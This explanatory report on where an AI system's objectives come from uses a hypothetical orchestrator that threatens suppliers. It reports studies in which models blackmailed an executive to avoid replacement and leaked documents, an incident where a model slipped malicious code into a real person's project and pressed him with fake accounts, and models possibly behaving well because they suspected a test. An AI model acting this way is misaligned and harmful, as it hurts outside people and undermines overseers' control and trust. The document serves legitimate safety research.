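**Audit** depends on knowing the error rates well. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of tasks had an origin other than the user. The detector flagged 6.8 per cent, which is far too high, but the auditor can correct for its known errors:

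true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

= (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02

This correction recovers the true 2 per cent, although most of the individual alarms were wrong. But the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate were really 6 per cent, the same 680 alarms would imply a true share of only 0.9 per cent. An auditor therefore needs a large set of clean runs to measure the rate. The auditor also needs the tracing to return "unknown" when it can't determine an origin, and separate results for each kind of origin.

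**Blame** has to be decided case by case, and a good average doesn't show that the system is right in a particular case. At 94 per cent precision, one in 18 origins the system identifies is wrong, so a company that disciplined people based on its output would regularly punish the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues, who built the DCFA method, offer it as an aid to diagnosis and warn against using it for automated judgement or accountability. Before holding the developer responsible for C's threat, the company should have the exact system prompt in use that day, reruns with and without the line about bargaining hard, and the developer's explanation of what the line was for.

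## Deciding where a system's objective resides

The company has good evidence that an old memory note made C's threat much more likely, so it corrects the note. A month later it switches the orchestrator to a newer model. Whether the threats return depends on where the objective was. If the old model tended to threaten suppliers even without the note, correcting the note only made threats rarer, and the newer model may have the same tendency.

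Goal provenance is where an objective came from, which can differ from its residence, where it is held now. The manager who wrote "Tell them we'll leave" may no longer work at the company, while the note based on that message still affects every renewal.

### What would have to be true

An objective resides in a part of a system if that part keeps the system working towards the outcome. This implies something different for each part. (A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use.)

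| Where the objective might reside | What would have to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The objective changes when the instruction does, whichever model is running | The manager asks for faster delivery, and the system stops pressing for a discount |
| The system prompt | The objective appears for every user whose agent has that prompt | All forty managers' orchestrators threaten suppliers |
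| The model's weights | The model pursues it under many prompts that don't suggest it | The same model threatens suppliers at other companies |
| The scaffold | The system pursues it with different models and prompts | The software always picks the draft likely to get the lowest price |
| No single part | Only certain combinations produce it | One model threatens after reading the note, and another ignores the note |

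The scaffold is the least obvious place to look, because its objective may not appear in any text. Suppose the orchestrator writes ten drafts of each brief, and the scaffold uses the one that a scoring program predicts will get the lowest price. The program ranks any threat above any polite request. If 15 per cent of drafts contain a threat, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Most suppliers would receive a threat, although the model rarely writes one and is never prompted to.

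Engineers can check these conditions by swapping one component, leaving the rest unchanged, and seeing whether the objective moves with that component. For a thorough test, they also move the component into a system that was behaving differently. If removing the note stops the threats but adding it to a polite system doesn't start them, the threats also depended on something else in the original system.

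### A second model in the supply case

Suppose the engineers put a different model behind the orchestrator and repeat the reruns, first with both the web page and the memory note present, then with both removed. The developer's line about bargaining hard stays in every run, as before.

| Orchestrator's model | Threats with both texts | Threats with neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 (interval 70% to 97%) | 3 of 20 (5% to 36%) | 75 points |
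| Second | 17 of 20 (64% to 95%) | 0 of 20 (0% to 16%) | 85 points |

Both models respond strongly to the two texts. Without the texts, the first model made three threats and the second made none, which is weak evidence that only the first has a tendency of its own to make threats. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a split this uneven would occur about 23 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in rates runs from −4 to 36 percentage points. If the true rates were 15 per cent and zero, the engineers would need about 50 runs of each model without the texts to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

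Even a reliable difference between the models wouldn't show that the objective resides in the first model's weights, because the first model may treat "Bargain hard on price" as permission to threaten, while the second treats it as a reason to ask twice. Removing that line too would help, but the engineers can't remove all the text, because the model needs a request to write a brief. The best evidence for a tendency in the weights would be threats made under many unrelated prompts.

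The engineers might still want to know how much of the first model's 90 per cent comes from the model and how much from the texts. If larger samples confirmed all four rates exactly, switching to the second model would lower the rate by 5 points with the texts present and by 15 points with them removed, so the model's effect would depend on the texts.

The answer also depends on the comparison model. Suppose a third model never threatens anyone, whatever it reads. Replacing the first model with the third removes all 90 points, while keeping the first model and removing the texts removes 75. These effects add up to 165 points, more than the original rate of 90. Shapley values would make the shares add up, but the first model's share would be 10 points in a comparison with the second model and 52.5 in a comparison with the third, and no neutral model exists to settle which share is right.

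The 80 runs can't even show whether the first two models respond differently to the texts. The texts' estimated effect is 10 points larger for the second model, but the interval runs from about −19 to 41. The engineers can reasonably report that the texts greatly increased threats under both models, without attributing one share of the threats to the model and another to the text.

### Assigning the objective to whoever introduced it

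One way to avoid this difficulty is to assign an objective to the person who introduced it. If a manager asks an assistant to arrange a trip, the trip is the manager's plan, even though the assistant picks the airline. In the supply case, the aim of paying less than last year belongs to the manager, whichever model is used. Ordinary records can often show who introduced an objective, without reruns. This approach also fits how people assign responsibility, since someone who gives an order is usually still responsible for it even if somebody else was free to refuse.

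The view works less well for the threat. The advice columnist had never heard of this supplier and gave the orchestrator no orders. The column's advice became an objective only when the orchestrator acted on it, and a more careful model might have ignored it. An account of where an objective resides therefore has to include the model that adopted it as well as the source of the text.

Some objectives also have no obvious introducer. In the ten-draft system, a defender of this view could name the developer who wrote the selection step, but if that developer never thought about threats, "introduced" means little more than "caused". The company may still want to hold the developer responsible for a careless design, but that wouldn't mean the developer wanted the threats.

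### Assigning it to the part that changes it

Engineers will probably prefer to say that an objective resides in whatever part of the system changes what the system pursues when they edit it. They can then test where an objective resides and see what to repair. They can also distinguish an instruction that affects the agent's work from one that sits unused in a prompt.

One objection is that too many parts qualify, since switching off the orchestrator's computer or breaking the email tool also stops the threats. A defender can reply that these changes stop the system from acting without changing its aim. With a broken email tool, the orchestrator would still write threatening briefs. A better test is whether editing a part changes the objective in a matching way. If the engineers edit the column to recommend 10 per cent and C's brief then demands 10 per cent, the column supplied the number.

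A harder objection to answer is that the result depends on which changes the engineers allow. Enough retraining could probably remove almost any objective, so if retraining counts, almost every objective resides in the weights. If only prompt edits count, far more objectives reside in the prompt. The engineers can consider only changes they might actually make, but the answer then depends partly on their own purposes. On this view, a threat that needs both a receptive model and a suggestive note resides in the combination of the two.

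### Choosing the most useful description

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, you predict a system's behaviour partly by attributing goals to it. On his view, attributing a goal is justified when it helps with prediction, and you don't have to find the goal in a particular component.

Several attributions can then be reasonable at once. The supplier can best predict the next email by treating the buyer's whole system as a negotiator that wants a discount. An engineer fixing C may do better to treat C as carrying out its brief and attribute the wish for a discount to the orchestrator. Both may be right, just as we can say either that a company bought the paper or that its purchasing department did.

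Critics worry that judging goals by their usefulness for prediction lets us attribute them too easily, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A single threatening email fits "get a lower price" and "offend the supplier" equally well. But the two goals would lead to different behaviour towards a supplier who raises prices when threatened, so a further test could help decide between them. The standard is fairly demanding if the predictions must cover untried cases.

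Some choices between descriptions of a system's objective would probably remain open after any amount of testing. Rerunning a model with notes about other subjects could, in many cases, distinguish "a model that wants discounts and takes hints from its notes" from "a model that does what its notes suggest". If both descriptions kept making the same predictions, it would be hard to say what an investigator had missed by choosing the more convenient one.

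### Testing whether behaviour adapts

An experiment can show whether an agent acts to bring about a particular outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

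Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The chances of getting cheese by going left and by going right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It would also change direction if the ice began to reverse most of its moves.

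To separate ends from means, the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. An algorithm that makes these comparisons for every variable can identify which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions serve.

The engineers could test the threat in a similar way by telling the orchestrator, truthfully within a simulation, that this supplier raises prices for customers who threaten to leave. If the briefs turn polite, the threat was a means to a lower price. If the threats continue, threatening may be a goal in itself, or it may be a habit that doesn't respond to consequences. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the habit would be more like the rock.

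To use the method, the investigator has to choose the variables in advance, be able to change how each one depends on the others, and make sure the agent can learn about the changes. The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that agents always choose optimally and break ties consistently, which is a poor description of a model that includes a threat in 18 of 20 runs. A log can't replace these experiments because it records what the agent did under only one set of consequences.

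The result also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If somebody altered a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reward, where the training process adapts to such changes but the finished policy doesn't.

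A language model seems to fall between these cases. Its weights are frozen, but it can respond when its context describes new consequences. The orchestrator might adapt quickly to news about prices while keeping some habit that only retraining would change.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

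MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The sum covers all the decisions, where d is the option chosen, s is the information available and n is the number of options. The expectation E is over what the system actually does. Each q is a model of how something pursuing U might behave. For every level of success at U, the measure uses the most random policy that reaches that level, so it covers agents that pursue U imperfectly as well as perfectly.

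A simpler mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best q also goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two options gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

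Suppose half of all suppliers give way to threats, the other half respond by raising their prices, and the orchestrator knows which is which. One orchestrator threatens 90 per cent of the suppliers who give way and 10 per cent of the others. It scores 0.37 for the objective of getting a lower price. A second orchestrator threatens 90 per cent of both kinds and scores zero, because its choices get the lower price half the time, no more often than chance. The second orchestrator sends far more threats, but there is less reason to think that it sends them to save money.

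To calculate this, the engineers had to know how each supplier would have responded to the brief the orchestrator didn't write. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point more generally, that observational data alone isn't enough and someone has to be able to run different policies in the environment.

The investigator also has to choose the outcomes. Any deterministic policy gets the top score for producing its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes is almost uninformative. If the investigator leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. For agents that follow instructions, the target has to include the instruction. If managers ask for a lower price in half the runs and faster delivery in the rest, an orchestrator that reliably gets whatever they ask for may look only weakly directed at price.

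One of the paper's experiments gives some support to the view that several objectives can fit the same behaviour. The researchers rewarded an agent on a 40-square grid for reaching a goal region, which they widened from one square to four. As the region grew, the agent's score for its true reward fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower objective covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was optimising. Similarly, an orchestrator that always takes the easiest saving might seem to have a particular interest in one supplier.

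A high score also doesn't show where in the system the objective resides, because π in the formula is the behaviour of the model, prompts and scaffold together. To separate their contributions, the engineers would have to swap parts and measure again, and they would face the same interactions.

### Subgoals that nobody wrote

The manager wanted a lower price, so the orchestrator tried to make the supplier fear losing a customer. That fear is a subgoal, an outcome an agent pursues because it leads to another. In the version where no text mentions a threat, a search for words stating the subgoal will find nothing, even though the subgoal depends on the manager's request.

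Subgoals can look exactly like final goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions D can affect a target T only through some intermediate S, then

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

If a threat can lower the price only by making the supplier expect to lose the contract, the orchestrator will appear at least as strongly directed at creating that expectation as at lowering the price. Behaviour in that one setting can't show which of the two it pursues for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting links could in principle show this. The engineers would fix the price in advance and see whether the orchestrator still tries to make the supplier expect to lose the contract.

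Investigators can also change the main objective and rerun the system. If the orchestrator threatens suppliers only when a manager asks for a discount, the threat is probably a subgoal that it derives anew each time. If it also threatens them over delivery dates and invoice addresses, the tendency is more general, and rewording the manager's request won't remove it. When a subgoal has no written source, the investigator's record should name the objective it served, the step where it first appeared, and the reruns that support the connection, because "the model" is too vague an origin to be useful.

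### Blackmail without an instruction

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would adopt harmful subgoals that nobody had asked for. In the tests, 16 models from several developers handled a fictional company's email. In some versions, the goal in the system prompt conflicted with the company's new plans. In others, the emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model. The emails also contained information the model could use to cause harm, such as evidence of an executive's affair that it could use for blackmail.

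Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could be enough to prompt harmful behavior. Some models blackmailed the executive to avoid replacement even without such a conflict, and some leaked confidential documents over a conflict of goals when nobody planned to replace them. In a control for the leaks, which told the model simply to help the company and didn't mention replacement, all the models refused to leak anything.

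The control is good evidence that the leaks depended on the text, but it doesn't show that the objective of leaking was in the text. No text contained an instruction to leak, and models that read the same emails behaved differently. In the version with a conflict, the final goal came from the system prompt and the model supplied the means. In the version with only a threat of replacement, even the final goal is uncertain. The model may have been trying to keep running, or continuing the story in the way its training made likely. The researchers varied the texts and the models but not the training, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

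Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, which suggests that changes to a model can greatly reduce such behaviour.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

A real incident let investigators vary instructions in a similar way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. All 43 runs used the same weights, so the weights can't fully explain why only some runs went wrong.

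The setting contributed to the attack, since AISI had left internet access on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ones. AISI had also not realised that it needed to forbid social engineering (manipulating people). Nobody had asked for anything except a solution to the exercise. The missing prohibition can help explain the attack, but it isn't a source of the objective.

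Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so it may have submitted malicious code because it mistakenly believed the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of the model's work so far, made just before it submitted the code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results or asked it direct questions.

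After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

| Summary given to Mythos 5 | Runs that continued the attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 added facts | 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% |
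| 16 added facts and "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 | 4% to 30% |

The attack therefore depended much more on whether the text forbade it than on the facts about the maintainer. A mistake about who the maintainer was seems a poor explanation, since correcting it did not change what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether he was real, Mythos 5 cited a file in his project that gives instructions to AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such a file.

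However, these replays start from a point when the summary already contained a plan of attack and described work the model had done on it. The results show what made Mythos 5 continue, but they provide much less evidence about why it first thought of attacking the maintainer. To learn that, the researchers would have to restart the run before the plan appeared.

They also gave the summaries to other models, in effect a component swap. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued it. An inherited plan was therefore enough to lead several models, but not all, to continue the attack.

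The mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions complicates attributing goals by how well they predict behavior. A goal of avoiding harm to real people predicts its answers well, while a goal of finishing the exercise predicts its actions. An investigator who relied on an interview would attribute the wrong objective to the agent that was doing the work.

The researchers built 100 other simulated exercises to test whether models would arrive at an attack without inheriting this plan. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking task.

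| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
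| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

All the models faced the same 100 scenarios, so the large differences are strong evidence that the model matters. But the same rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it predicted that the attack would be difficult, so it might have attacked in an easier setting. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

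The low rates for newer Anthropic models may mean that training removed the tendency, or that the models behaved well because they suspected a test of their alignment. The newer models mentioned this suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. If test awareness explains the improvement, the objective may still be present in ordinary use.

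Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finished tasks in a way that favoured convenient conclusions, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training. Someone with access could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in how strongly the training rewards finishing a task, then giving both the same exercises. If only the copy with the stronger reward attacked outsiders, that would be good evidence that training caused the tendency. The tendency would still lead to an attack on one maintainer only in a particular exercise, one with a blocked route and an open internet connection.
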